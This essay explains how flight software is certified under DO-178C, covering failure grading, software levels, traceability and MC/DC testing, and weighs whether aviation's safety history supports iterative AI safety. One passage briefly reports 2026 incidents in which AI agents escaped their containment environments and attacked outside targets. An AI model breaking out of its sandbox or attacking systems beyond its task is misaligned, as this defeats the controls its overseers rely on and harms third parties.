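# Flight software assurance and what aviation's safety record says about iterative AI safety

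## The argument from aviation to AI

Flight software is the software in an aircraft's onboard systems, such as its flight controls, engines and cockpit displays. Every modern airliner depends on it. It is also relevant to a dispute about artificial intelligence, because people who expect AI to become safe often cite aviation as the precedent. Early aeroplanes crashed often, but over several decades engineers found the causes and fixed them, and airline travel became very safe. The argument is that AI will become safe in the same way, as developers build a system, see where it fails, correct it and build a better one.

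The best-known advocate of the comparison is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He made the comparison in 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, and he now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. He has not become more worried about the dangers of AI since then, as the headline of an article by Forlini (2026) indicates, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

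### LeCun's turbojets

In June 2023 LeCun responded to people who could not see how anyone would make human-level AI safe. He compared their question to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Fortune, 2023). Nobody had built a turbojet by then, but engineers eventually made them "incredibly reliable and safe". On LeCun's view, nobody can work out how to make a machine safe before there is a design to work on, so the lack of an answer today is no reason for alarm. He added that if people realise a system isn't safe, "you just don't build it", which assumes they will realise in time.

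LeCun gave a fuller version in an interview from the same year, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who holds that a superintelligent system with a slight flaw would escape human control as soon as somebody switched it on. LeCun said nobody would build one that way, because it would be like building the first transatlantic jet, loading a thousand people onto it without any tests and hoping it didn't blow up. He said airliners took "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering" to become as safe as they are. He also said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes real expertise, and that the same is true of AI.

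TIME's editors inserted a note in this answer to say that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety had cost thousands of passengers their lives. The reminder is fair, but "trial and error" is the editors' phrase, and with it they attribute to LeCun a slightly different story from the one he told. In his example, the stupid thing is to carry passengers before testing the aircraft. His answer therefore gives two accounts of how jets became safe, one about decades of refinement and one about careful work before anybody boards, and he doesn't separate them.

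Elsewhere he has argued from refinement alone. In a tweet, he dismissed the idea that anyone could "solve" AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), let alone in four years. He wrote that nobody solves safety for turbojets, cars or rockets either, and that engineering for reliability is "always a process of continuous & iterative refinement".

LeCun also claims in the TIME interview that designers can hard-wire objectives into an AI system so that "by construction" it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. If that works, the safety comes from the design rather than from refinement after a run of failures. He described the mechanism at more length in July 2025, in an on-stage conversation with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). People would give the system an objective and some guardrails, and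 it could do nothing except pursue the objective within them. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, don't work like this. Their only objective comes from the user's prompt, which LeCun called a very weak specification because everything then depends on how the developer trained the model.

The scheme leaves open which guardrails to build in, and even if a system cannot break its guardrails, its safety depends on how well they are chosen. In 2025 LeCun acknowledged that choosing them was "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. In 2023 he had compared the task with designing laws for people and thought it easier than others claimed. His "by construction" claim is about an architecture he would like to see replace language models, which he doesn't expect to reach human-level intelligence. In December 2025, on *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The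 Information Bottleneck, he said that training ever larger language models would never achieve this.

LeCun returned to aviation in the same conversation with Thompson. He said that the chance of some AI system doing something dangerous to at least some people was about the same as the chance that the next jetliner you board will blow up, again because engineers had spent decades working on the reliability of jets and "kind of fine-tuning them". Taken literally, the comparison is lopsided because it sets every AI system anybody might build against a single flight. He seems to mean that well-engineered AI will be about as trustworthy as a well-engineered aircraft.

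Thompson objected that jetliners come from one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world. He said Boeing has to satisfy many specifications before it can build a new engine, whereas AI companies were "charging ahead" with next to no regulation. LeCun saw no such difference. He said AI systems for medical diagnosis or driver assistance already have to be carefully tested and approved by a government agency, and chatbots don't because their risk of major harm is small. LeCun thereby concedes that official approval before use is normal for any system that could do serious damage, which leaves only the question of which AI systems those are.

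LeCun was still using the comparison in October 2026. By then Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, had raised fears of losing control of AI, and the industry was arguing about whether to slow down. LeCun opposed a slowdown at an event in Seoul on 12 October. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as saying that AI development, given proper safety standards, is safer than building a jet. LeCun also argued that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. In 2025 he had said that AI would reach the level of a rat or a cat before it reached ours, which would leave time to work out how to make it safe.

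In the previous months, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped the environments meant to contain them and attacked outside targets in a series of alarming incidents. LeCun called these an engineering problem at companies that did not yet know enough about cybersecurity, according to 서울신문's *지미 리 “소버린 AI 핵심은 ‘모델’ 아닌 ‘운영’* (2026), a newspaper report of the same event. Someone who expects AI to follow aviation would see the incidents this way, as faults of a young industry that engineers will learn to prevent.

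### OpenAI and iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for iteration but hardly mentions aeroplanes. Its case rests on a view of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can, will arrive. OpenAI used to expect a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, a developer could only practise for the moment, by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they look. OpenAI says it did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first held back for fear of misuse.

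OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a long series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, it argues, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and they learn most by putting it into use, a practice it calls iterative deployment. Real use shows how people misuse a system and where it goes wrong, and society gets time to adapt while the changes are still small. Most of these benefits would disappear if AI progress came in a sudden jump, and OpenAI acknowledges that people judged the release of ChatGPT differently depending on which kind of progress they expected.

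OpenAI assesses its models before deployment as well as after, and says the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised. The company says it might test a future model in a secure setting, or limit it to trusted users, if the model's risks outweigh its benefits. It also admits that what developers learn from earlier models, or from other training methods, is "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which limits any argument from iteration.

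In the document, OpenAI cites aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving cars as models of layered defence, in which several safeguards would all have to fail before anyone came to harm. It does not claim that aviation became safe through iteration.

### Higgins and the airlines

James Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, does make that claim, and he supports it with aviation's history. His article *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* puts the number of deaths in civil aviation at about 185,000 and the number of aeroplane accidents at more than 89,000. The first accident came on the first day of powered flight, in 1903, and the first death five years later. Investigators reconstructed crashes to look for their causes, and manufacturers and airlines then made changes. For instance, the industry fitted landing gear warnings only after accidents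 in which pilots had forgotten to lower the gear. When Higgins wrote the article, he put a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million, presumably per flight, though he doesn't specify.

The second half of Higgins's article describes how the industry came to rely less on the old way of learning, which he calls a heavy price to pay. In 1997 airlines, unions and government bodies set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members agreed to share their data and not to compete on safety. Analysts now check recordings from every flight for signs of trouble, such as runway approaches that have become too fast or badly aligned. Anyone who works in the system can report a hazard anonymously and without fear of punishment. The aim is to catch the precursors of an accident before it happens.

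Higgins thinks AI companies are still like the early aviators, each working alone and mostly waiting for a mistake before acting. He would like them to form a body like the Safety Team, and he suggests a button on every AI product for reporting unsafe output to both the company and that body. LeCun and Higgins both argue from aviation, but LeCun is reassured by its decades of refinement, while Higgins wants AI to get past the stage at which refinement depended on crashes.

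Others draw a lesson about precautions from the same industry. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's framework for handling severe risks before he left the company, wrote in 2026 that AI laboratories should work as aviation and nuclear power do. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports his reasoning that people will inevitably make mistakes, so a laboratory needs redundant safeguards and careful planning to keep any one mistake from causing a disaster. Robinson had in mind the same summer incidents that LeCun blamed on inexperience.

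### What iterative AI safety means

Iterative AI safety is the view that developers make AI safe by releasing or testing successive systems, finding their failures and correcting them. Developers don't have to wait for disasters to do this. A laboratory that provokes a failure in a sealed test environment and then retrains the model is iterating, and so is a company that reads its users' complaints after a launch. But the view does require developers to learn something from each system that they can use on the next, and to learn it by observing how real systems behave.

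OpenAI's iterative deployment is the clearest example of the iterative view, and the case for it doesn't depend on aviation. LeCun's remarks on fine tuning are another example, and they use aviation as evidence, but his guardrails "by construction" are a different approach. Higgins supports a version of the iterative view that relies on shared data and early warnings more than on accidents.

### Flight software and the authorities that approve it

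On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's sidestick sends an electrical signal to computers, and their software calculates how far to move the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft. No cable or rod joins the stick to the ailerons. Most airliners designed since then use this system, called fly-by-wire. Software also meters fuel to the engines, runs the autopilot, draws the displays that show pilots their speed and height, and sounds the warnings. A serious error in some of these programs could cause a crash.

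Before an airliner can enter service, a regulator must approve its design; the manufacturer's own assurance that it is safe is not enough. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives this approval by issuing a type certificate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same in the European Union. The FAA leads on a new Boeing and EASA on a new Airbus, and each reviews the other's approval before accepting the aircraft. The FAA delegates much of the detailed checking to the manufacturer's own staff, under its supervision. Both authorities approve software only as part of the aircraft, engine or piece of equipment it runs in.

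Investigating accidents is a separate job, done in most countries by a separate organisation, such as the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States or the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses in France. The two jobs were once closer together. Higgins notes that the 1938 American law that created a forerunner of the FAA put an Air Safety Board inside it. Investigators work backwards from an accident to its causes, using wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance papers. They can recommend changes but not order them. The FAA or EASA can order changes by issuing an airworthiness directive, which obliges operators to inspect or repair every aircraft of the type. People who say that aviation learned from its crashes mostly mean this process. Engineers who approve a design, by contrast, have to judge from analysis, tests and documents how an aircraft will behave before it has carried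 any passengers.

Flight software is a difficult case for the argument that aviation shows a technology becomes safe by correcting its failures. Developers check the software before it flies, under guidance called DO-178C that the FAA and EASA both accept. When researchers wrote the main studies of its safety record, nobody had attributed a single airliner crash in passenger service to a software error. The industry learned a great deal about metal, weather and pilots from crashes, but it cannot have learned to write dependable flight software that way. Anyone who makes the argument from aviation therefore has to say which software failures the industry learned from. The record doesn't prove that checking made the software safe either, since software can have a clean record for reasons unrelated to how carefully it was checked.

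## What counts as learning from accidents

The word "iteration" covers several ways in which aviation has corrected its mistakes. Engineers may discover a fault through a crash, a scare on an ordinary flight that everyone survived, a flight test, or a bench test or calculation before anything has flown. Here, accident learning means changing designs, rules or training because of what an accident revealed. It is only one way of learning from failure, though people who argue from aviation to AI often treat it as the only one.

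### Four sources of correction

Accidents are by far the most harmful source of safety lessons. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* sets out the broad definition used by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel. An accident is an event in the operation of an aircraft in which somebody dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft is damaged and needs repair, or the aircraft goes missing. Everyone hears about a fatal crash, including rival airlines and manufacturers, so the lesson spreads widely. It spreads slowly, though, because the official report usually takes a year or more and the change it recommends can take several more years.

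Incidents in service do much less harm, perhaps frightening people, diverting a flight or requiring repairs. National investigators such as AAIB Mongolia use the standard definition of an incident, which is an occurrence other than an accident that "affects or could affect the safety of operation". Often only the crew knows about an incident, and sometimes even they don't, which is why the anonymous reports and routine flight recordings that Higgins describes matter so much. An airline that learns of an incident can change its own procedures within days. Changing the aircraft takes longer, and there may be less pressure to do it when nobody has died.

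In flight tests, a few professionals take the risk instead of a cabin full of passengers. Michael O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight test engineer, explains that testers limit even that risk by starting in the conditions where they trust the design most. After some taxiing, the first flight is often just a take-off, a short trip around the airfield and a landing. Testers then try more demanding conditions one step at a time, and their results determine the limits within which ordinary pilots must fly. The manufacturer and the regulator see what goes wrong, but outsiders may never hear of it. The manufacturer can correct the design before it delivers any aircraft, although reworking something already built may take months.

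The least harmful failures happen on the ground, where a model wing performs badly in a wind tunnel or a reviewer spots a mistake in a program. Engineers lose working time, but they can correct some of these failures the same day. Some involve no hardware. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the example of a fire in the cargo hold. Designers foresee the danger and add a system to detect and put out fires. They then have to ask what happens if that system fails and what new dangers it introduces, and revise the design again. This is iteration in the ordinary sense, even though no fire has occurred. But on the ground, engineers find only the failures that they think to look for or that their equipment can reproduce.

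### From a crash to a rule

Countries investigate accidents under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the treaty that ICAO administers. IFALPA, an international pilots' federation, summarizes the July 2024 edition in *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). Each country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who might interfere. Independence from the regulator matters because the regulator approved the aircraft and oversees the airline, so its mistakes may be among the causes.

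The country where the accident happened normally runs the investigation, though it can delegate it to another country. It must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where the airline is based. Each may send a representative and advisers. If a Brazilian airline's Airbus crashed in Kenya, for instance, French and Brazilian investigators would have a right to take part.

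For accidents that attract wide public attention, investigators should publish the established facts within 30 days. They then work out the causes, including what IFALPA calls "deeper systemic causes", and send a draft of the final report to the other countries involved. Those countries have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time, and the investigators append any comments they reject. The investigators should publish the final report within twelve months if possible. If they don't, they must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

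The sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and Uniting Aviation stresses that investigators do not assign blame or liability. The rule is practical because people who expect to be prosecuted have a strong incentive to keep quiet. Rushby warned in 2011 that a move towards criminal cases in some countries threatened the benefits of honest investigation.

The report ends with safety recommendations, and the regulator decides whether to act on them. If the fault is in a particular type of aircraft, engine or component, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, which in an emergency binds operators as soon as they receive it. If the problem affects airlines in general, the regulator has to change the operating rules, which means publishing a proposal, collecting comments, weighing the costs and giving airlines time to comply. A regulator can also act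 before the investigators have finished, as the FAA did in 1974.

### Crashes into terrain

For decades, qualified crews flew working aircraft into the ground without realising they were about to hit it. Engineers call this controlled flight into terrain. Rushby says that such crashes once accounted for half of all aviation deaths.

According to the background section of a later FAA rule, several studies in the early 1970s found that a ground proximity warning system (GPWS) could have prevented many of the accidents in which aircraft flew into the ground. The system uses a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it, and sounds an alarm when that height is shrinking dangerously fast. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended it.

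On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 85 passengers and seven crew. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system (GPWS), and the crash was the latest of many similar ones, as AOPA's *Enhanced ground proximity warning systems come of age* recounts. Before the year was out, the FAA ordered airlines to fit GPWS to their large turbine-powered aircraft, and the Flight Safety Foundation notes that it did so without waiting for the accident report. It could act quickly because researchers had already studied the earlier crashes and engineers had already built the device. The response looks much slower when measured from those earlier crashes.

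The FAA also ordered a system for reporting incidents, so that people could correct unsafe conditions "before an accident occurs". Flight 514 had shown the need for one. Six weeks before that crash, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

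GPWS prevented many crashes, but it had a serious weakness. It relied on a radio altimeter, which measures only the distance to the ground below the aircraft, so the alarm may come too late when the ground rises steeply. In 1992 the FAA extended the GPWS requirement to all turbine-powered aircraft with ten or more passenger seats, but this did not fix the weakness. In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 with GPWS flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, only seconds after the alarm sounded, and 159 people died.

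By then engineers had developed Enhanced GPWS (EGPWS), which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain and obstacles and can therefore warn of a mountain that is still some way ahead. After Cali, the Safety Board recommended that the FAA examine EGPWS and require it if it proved effective. The FAA commissioned two studies from the government's Volpe transport research centre. SKYbrary's *TAWS* (2006) reports their finding that EGPWS could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of the accidents they analysed.

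The FAA published its proposed rule on 26 August 1998 (Federal Register, 1998) and issued the final rule on 29 March 2000. Operators had until 29 March 2005 to fit the equipment to turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats (NBAA, *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*). The deadline came more than nine years after the Cali crash, even though the equipment was already available when the Safety Board recommended it. Some operators fitted it earlier, but the rule did not require the others to do so.

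Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* says that the rate of crashes into terrain has fallen by a factor of seven from its 1998 level, and that almost 99 per cent of flights now use aircraft with some form of terrain warning. Satellite navigation and better approach procedures spread in the same period, so EGPWS may not account for the whole decline. Rushby nevertheless credits it with largely eliminating these crashes and calls it the most significant recent improvement in aircraft safety.

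He adds that EGPWS is possible only with software. The industry learned from crashes that pilots needed to know about the ground ahead, but not how to write a program that would tell them reliably. The program has to identify dangerous terrain early enough for pilots to climb, without so many false alarms that they stop believing it. Its developers had to get most of this right before airlines relied on it. EGPWS, the best example in recent aviation history of learning from accidents, therefore also depended on engineers' ability to produce dependable software by means other than learning from accidents.

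### The Wright brothers

The invention of the aeroplane is harder to classify. In *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, on his blog The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford says that the Wright brothers used "an empirical, trial-and-error approach" because no theory was good enough to guide them and some of the published data was wrong. In his view, they could not have learned to control an aeroplane without building and testing one, nor could they make flying completely safe. Orville Wright crashed during a demonstration in 1908, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. Crawford says that commercial aviation became safe "incrementally, iteratively, over decades".

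One reader replied that this is technically true but misleading. Testing an aeroplane that nobody could control was very dangerous, so the Wright brothers had to solve most of the problem without such tests. They also lacked a reliable theory, so they learned from kites, birds, a wind tunnel and separate tests of individual parts. On this reading, the Wrights are a model of how to get a design mostly right with very few dangerous trials of the whole machine.

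The Wright brothers' work supports this reply. To find out whether twisting the wings would make an aircraft roll, they built a biplane kite five feet across and flew it in the breeze. Mississippi State University's *Doing It Wright* describes this habit of testing one part at a time as central to their success. Next they built full-size gliders, which they sometimes flew as kites with nobody aboard. According to NASA, the 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had predicted from the data of Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer who had died in a glider crash. The brothers then decided to measure lift themselves.

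That autumn they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan and used it to test miniature wings. In 1902 they returned to North Carolina with a new glider and made nearly a thousand flights, according to Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*. NASA's *Aircraft flown as a kite* reports that the wind tunnel results had improved the design and that the brothers had also corrected a coefficient in their calculations that was too high. They first flew with an engine in December 1903.

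Their rivals also iterated, but on whole aircraft, and they learned much less because it was hard to tell what had caused a failure. Mississippi State University's *The Design and Test Strategy of Invention* explains that a test flight of a complete machine shows how well everything works together, but not which part is to blame. An inventor who tested one version on a calm day and the next on a windy one might conclude that his changes had made it worse. Some inventors threw out the good features of a design and kept the bad ones, so their early models flew better than the later ones.

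Crawford's essay contains much of the evidence for the reply. He describes how the Wright brothers flew low, chose a beach with soft sand to land on, and concentrated on control before they added an engine. The disagreement is mostly about what "trial and error" means. The Wrights relied on it in the sense of learning from physical experiments that often fail, but before 1903 they mostly avoided flying aeroplanes, crashing them and trying again. Accidents played some part, since Lilienthal's death spurred them to take up the problem, but most of what they knew about lift and control came from the workshop and from glider flights.

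The same reader asked what the equivalent of a wind tunnel would be for AI. *What green lights for AGI would look like* argues that nobody can safely test an intelligent computation by simulating it, because simulating it means running it. That is a difference from aeronautics, but it doesn't rule out every bench test. The Wrights used their wind tunnel to test small wings rather than a whole aeroplane, and relied on the results carrying over to large wings. The value of similar tests for AI depends largely on whether results from smaller or more restricted systems carry over to more powerful ones.

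### A fleet that never crashes

A fleet of airliners could become extremely safe over thirty years without having a single accident, if its pilots reported every near miss, investigators examined each one as thoroughly as a crash, and the manufacturer changed the aircraft accordingly. The fleet would not have become safe by learning from accidents, but its engineers would have corrected hundreds of faults that they had failed to foresee and had found in service, with passengers aboard. Its record would therefore be no proof that engineers can get everything right beforehand.

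Now imagine a second fleet that has also gone thirty years without an accident, but whose operators never report or investigate anything. Either its engineers found the serious faults before it entered service, or it has been lucky. The two fleets have the same accident record, so the record alone can't show which kind of learning took place. To find out, one would have to read the incident reports and check what the manufacturer changed because of them.

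Luck also affects which failures count as accidents. The United and TWA crews approaching Dulles made much the same mistake, but only the TWA flight hit the mountain, killing 92 people. Investigators could have learned most of what they learned from the crash by studying the United crew's earlier escape.

Flight software resembles the first fleet more than the second. Rushby reports that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, but he also mentions lesser accidents and incidents. One reason he gives for why the industry's software guidance seems to work is that investigators examine all accidents and incidents, and what they learn informs later standards. Developers may have learned to write dependable flight software without any such crashes. Saying they learned without accidents of any kind is a stronger claim, because ICAO's definition of an accident includes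 events in which nobody dies. A record without crashes cannot establish the even stronger claim that they learned without failures.

If flight software became dependable without fatal crashes, a technology can become safe without first going through a period of disasters. But OpenAI's case for iterative deployment relies mainly on smaller failures, so flight software is a counterexample only if its developers could have made it dependable without those failures too.

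## How flight software is assured before it flies

Engineers look for mistakes in flight software through reviews, tests and extensive record-keeping. This section follows one function through that process. On an imaginary airliner, a program controls when pumps move fuel from the outer wing tanks into the feed tanks, which supply the engines. If the program does this incorrectly, the engines could stop with tonnes of fuel still aboard.

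### From a hazard to a software level

Engineers start with the whole aircraft, listing the functions it needs and asking what would happen if each one failed. They use two guides from SAE International, an engineering society: ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A, on assessing their safety. According to LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools, engineers following ARP4754B do this analysis before they develop the system.

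A software function can fail in several ways. A fuel program, for example, might stop pumping (loss of function), pump fuel into the wrong wing (malfunction), or start the pumps during take-off when nobody has asked for it (unintended function). Rushby notes that loss of function is often the least serious of these. A crew that knows its pumps have stopped can head for the nearest airport, but it may not notice fuel moving to one side until the aircraft is hard to control.

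The engineers then grade each failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. A catastrophic condition would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. A hazardous one would greatly reduce safety margins, or leave the pilots so overloaded or distressed that they cannot be relied on to do their work properly. Major and minor conditions have milder effects of the same kinds, and some conditions do not affect safety. The worse the condition, the rarer it has to be, and a catastrophic one may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The regulations also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

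The software level depends on the worst condition that an error in the software could lead to. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic condition, level B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for no effect.

Designers can sometimes lower the level by changing the system around the software. Rushby gives the example of replacing a level A program with a level C program and a level A monitor. On the imaginary airliner, the monitor would be a small separate program that shut off the pumps if the fuel in the wings became too unbalanced. It would turn a malfunction into a loss of function, which the crew can handle, and it would be small enough for engineers to check very thoroughly. However, a faulty monitor could shut off working pumps. Suppose the designers decide against a monitor. The fuel program is then level A, because starving both engines would be catastrophic.

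### The objectives for each level

For each level except E, DO-178C lists objectives that developers must achieve and document. One objective is that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. DO-178C also describes activities that would achieve each objective, but developers may propose others, subject to the regulator's approval.

DO-178C is an acceptable way to show that software complies with the regulations, but not the only one, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). A company that chooses DO-178C should meet every objective for the software's level. If it prefers another means, it must satisfy EASA that the software will be equally safe.

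The number of objectives depends on the edition of the standard. Rushby's 2011 paper gives 66, 65, 57 and 28 for levels A to D under the previous edition, DO-178B. For DO-178C, Rapita Systems, another company that sells testing tools, gives 71, 69, 62 and 26. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) also gives 71 for the most critical software. The older figures still have some practical importance because EASA lets companies with a sound DO-178B process keep using it for new software, under certain conditions.

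| Software level | Worst failure condition | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | DO-178C objectives that need independence (Rapita Systems' count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The biggest step is from level D to level C. At level D the developers must show that the software requirements follow from the system's requirements and that the finished program meets them, but no objective covers the quality of the source code. At level C they must also write low-level requirements, check them along with the design and source code, follow written standards, and show that their tests have run every statement.

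Level B adds only seven objectives to those of Level C, according to *Explicate ’78*, by the NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018). Three concern whether the requirements and design suit the computer that will run the program, three concern whether engineers can verify the requirements, design and code, and one is a stricter measure of testing. Level A adds two more. One is the strictest measure of testing, modified condition/decision coverage. The other is an extra check on any machine code that the compiler adds, when it translates the source code for the computer, that has no counterpart in the source.

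### Plans, requirements and code

The developers of the fuel program begin by writing five plans. In the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, they explain to the regulator how they intend to meet the objectives. The others cover development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. The developers also write their own standards for requirements, design and code, so that reviewers have definite criteria to check against.

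They then take the system requirements that apply to software, such as a requirement that each feed tank hold at least a set amount of fuel for as long as the other tanks can supply it. They use these to write high-level requirements, which describe what the program must do but not how. For example, the program shall pump fuel into a feed tank when the tank is below its minimum and either automatic transfer is on or the crew has selected manual transfer.

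Before anyone relies on the high-level requirements, reviewers check them against seven objectives in DO-178C. As Rushby reads them in his 2015 report, two of these objectives are the most important. They establish that the high-level requirements correctly cover everything in the system requirements and that they contain nothing extra. The other five mostly make those two judgements more trustworthy. One of the five is that the requirements are verifiable. If a requirement said only that the program should pump fuel "promptly", reviewers could not be sure what it meant, and no test could settle whether the program met it.

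Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them. For the fuel program, they would specify how often to read the fuel sensors, how to combine their readings and what to do if one sensor reports an impossible quantity. The design also includes the software architecture, meaning the parts of the program and how they exchange data. Where several programs share a computer, the architecture has to prevent a fault in one from corrupting another's memory or using up its processor time. Engineers call this partitioning, and they have to show that it works even at level D.

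Programmers then write the source code, and reviewers compare it with the low-level requirements. A compiler turns the source code into executable code, which the developers load onto the same type of computer that will fly. Some tests have to run on that computer, because a program can work on an engineer's desktop machine and fail on the flight computer.

DO-178C doesn't require teams to write the requirements, design and code in that order. Teams usually move back and forth between them, and some write the code first and work out the requirements from it. Requirements written this way may just describe what the code does, including its mistakes. Reviewers can then confirm that the code meets its requirements without learning whether it does the right thing.

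Configuration management applies to all of this work. Every document, program and test has a version number, and nobody may change an approved version without a recorded review. This control is necessary because the evidence for the fuel program applies only to the version that the engineers reviewed and tested. Even the compiler's version matters, since a different version may produce slightly different machine code from the same source.

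An engineer who finds a fault opens a problem report. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, explains that under DO-178C the developers must consider how any correction affects the system requirements and inform the system's designers. This iteration happens on the ground, but faults can remain afterward. The final summary for the regulator lists the problem reports still open, with their possible effects on safety and a justification for leaving them open. Certified software can therefore fly with known faults if the regulator accepts the justification.

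Quality assurance staff check that people followed the plans. They must notice if a team skipped its design reviews to meet a deadline, but they don't have to judge whether the fuel program pumps fuel correctly. DO-178C extends these checks to suppliers, so a company that buys part of the program must have evidence about how the supplier worked. Before delivery, the staff also confirm that somebody can rebuild the program from the archived source code.

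### Tracing requirements to code and back

Traceability means recording links from each requirement to the more detailed requirements, code and tests based on it. The system requirement about the feed tanks links to several high-level requirements. Each of those links to low-level requirements, and each low-level requirement links to the code that implements it. The requirements also link to test cases, which link to their results.

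Following the links from requirements down to code and tests reveals omissions. If the requirement to respond to the crew's manual switch has no code linked to it, somebody forgot to write the code. If it has code but no test, nobody has checked that the code works.

Tracing upwards from the code to the requirements reveals code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer wrote a routine that runs the pumps for ten seconds whenever the computer starts, to help with bench testing, and never removed it. The routine might work perfectly, and the software might pass every test of its requirements. But a reviewer who looked for the requirement that the routine serves wouldn't find one. In flight, the routine would be an unintended function of the kind that the safety engineers worried about at the beginning.

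Software designers can legitimately add requirements that the system requirements don't mention. For example, they might find during software design that the program needs to restart itself if a calculation takes too long. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the developers must pass it to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. Those engineers may find that a restart stops the pumps for three seconds, and they must decide whether that matters.

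According to the FAA's guide for its engineers, DO-178C made trace data a separate item in the records, with links that explicitly run both ways, but did not otherwise change how the engineers evaluate the data. The new edition therefore mostly spelled out existing practice.

Traceability shows that each requirement has code meant to implement it, but not that the code is correct. The links from a requirement to its code can be complete even if the code does the opposite of what the requirement specifies, so engineers also need reviews and tests to check the code.

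### Testing and coverage

Test engineers write tests from the requirements, not the code. They test ordinary cases, such as a tank that slowly drains, and abnormal ones, such as a sensor that suddenly reports a negative quantity. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. The measure becomes stricter as the software level rises.

The decision to start the pump shows the difference. Let A stand for "the feed tank is below its minimum", B for "automatic transfer is on" and C for "the crew has selected manual transfer". The pump should run when A and (B or C) is true. Each condition can be true or false, which makes eight combinations.

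At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. A single test in which the pump starts would run the statement that starts it. At level B, the tests must also make every decision come out both true and false, so the engineers need another test in which the pump stays off. They could use TTF, in which the tank is low (A is true), automatic transfer is on (B is true) and manual transfer is off (C is false), and FTF, which differs only in that the tank is full enough (A is false). Both tests would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the manual switch and written "A and B".

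Level A software needs modified condition/decision coverage, usually shortened to MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the other conditions stay the same. Four of the eight combinations are enough here:

| Test | A: tank low | B: automatic on | C: manual selected | Should the pump run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
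| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the pump runs in the first but not the second, so this pair isolates A. Likewise, TTF and TFF isolate B, and TFT and TFF isolate C. If the programmer has forgotten the manual switch, TFT will expose the mistake, because the pump will stay off when it should run. The number of tests saved grows with the number of conditions. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but as few as eleven tests can isolate every condition.

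The four tests do not catch every mistake. In many programming languages "and" takes priority over "or", so a programmer who leaves out the brackets gets (A and B) or C. This faulty version passes all four tests, and the tests achieve complete MC/DC on it, so the coverage figure alone would not reveal the mistake. The pump runs when it should be off only if the tank is full enough and the crew has selected manual transfer, as in FTT or FFT. A good tester would probably think of that case from the requirement, and a reviewer might notice the missing brackets.

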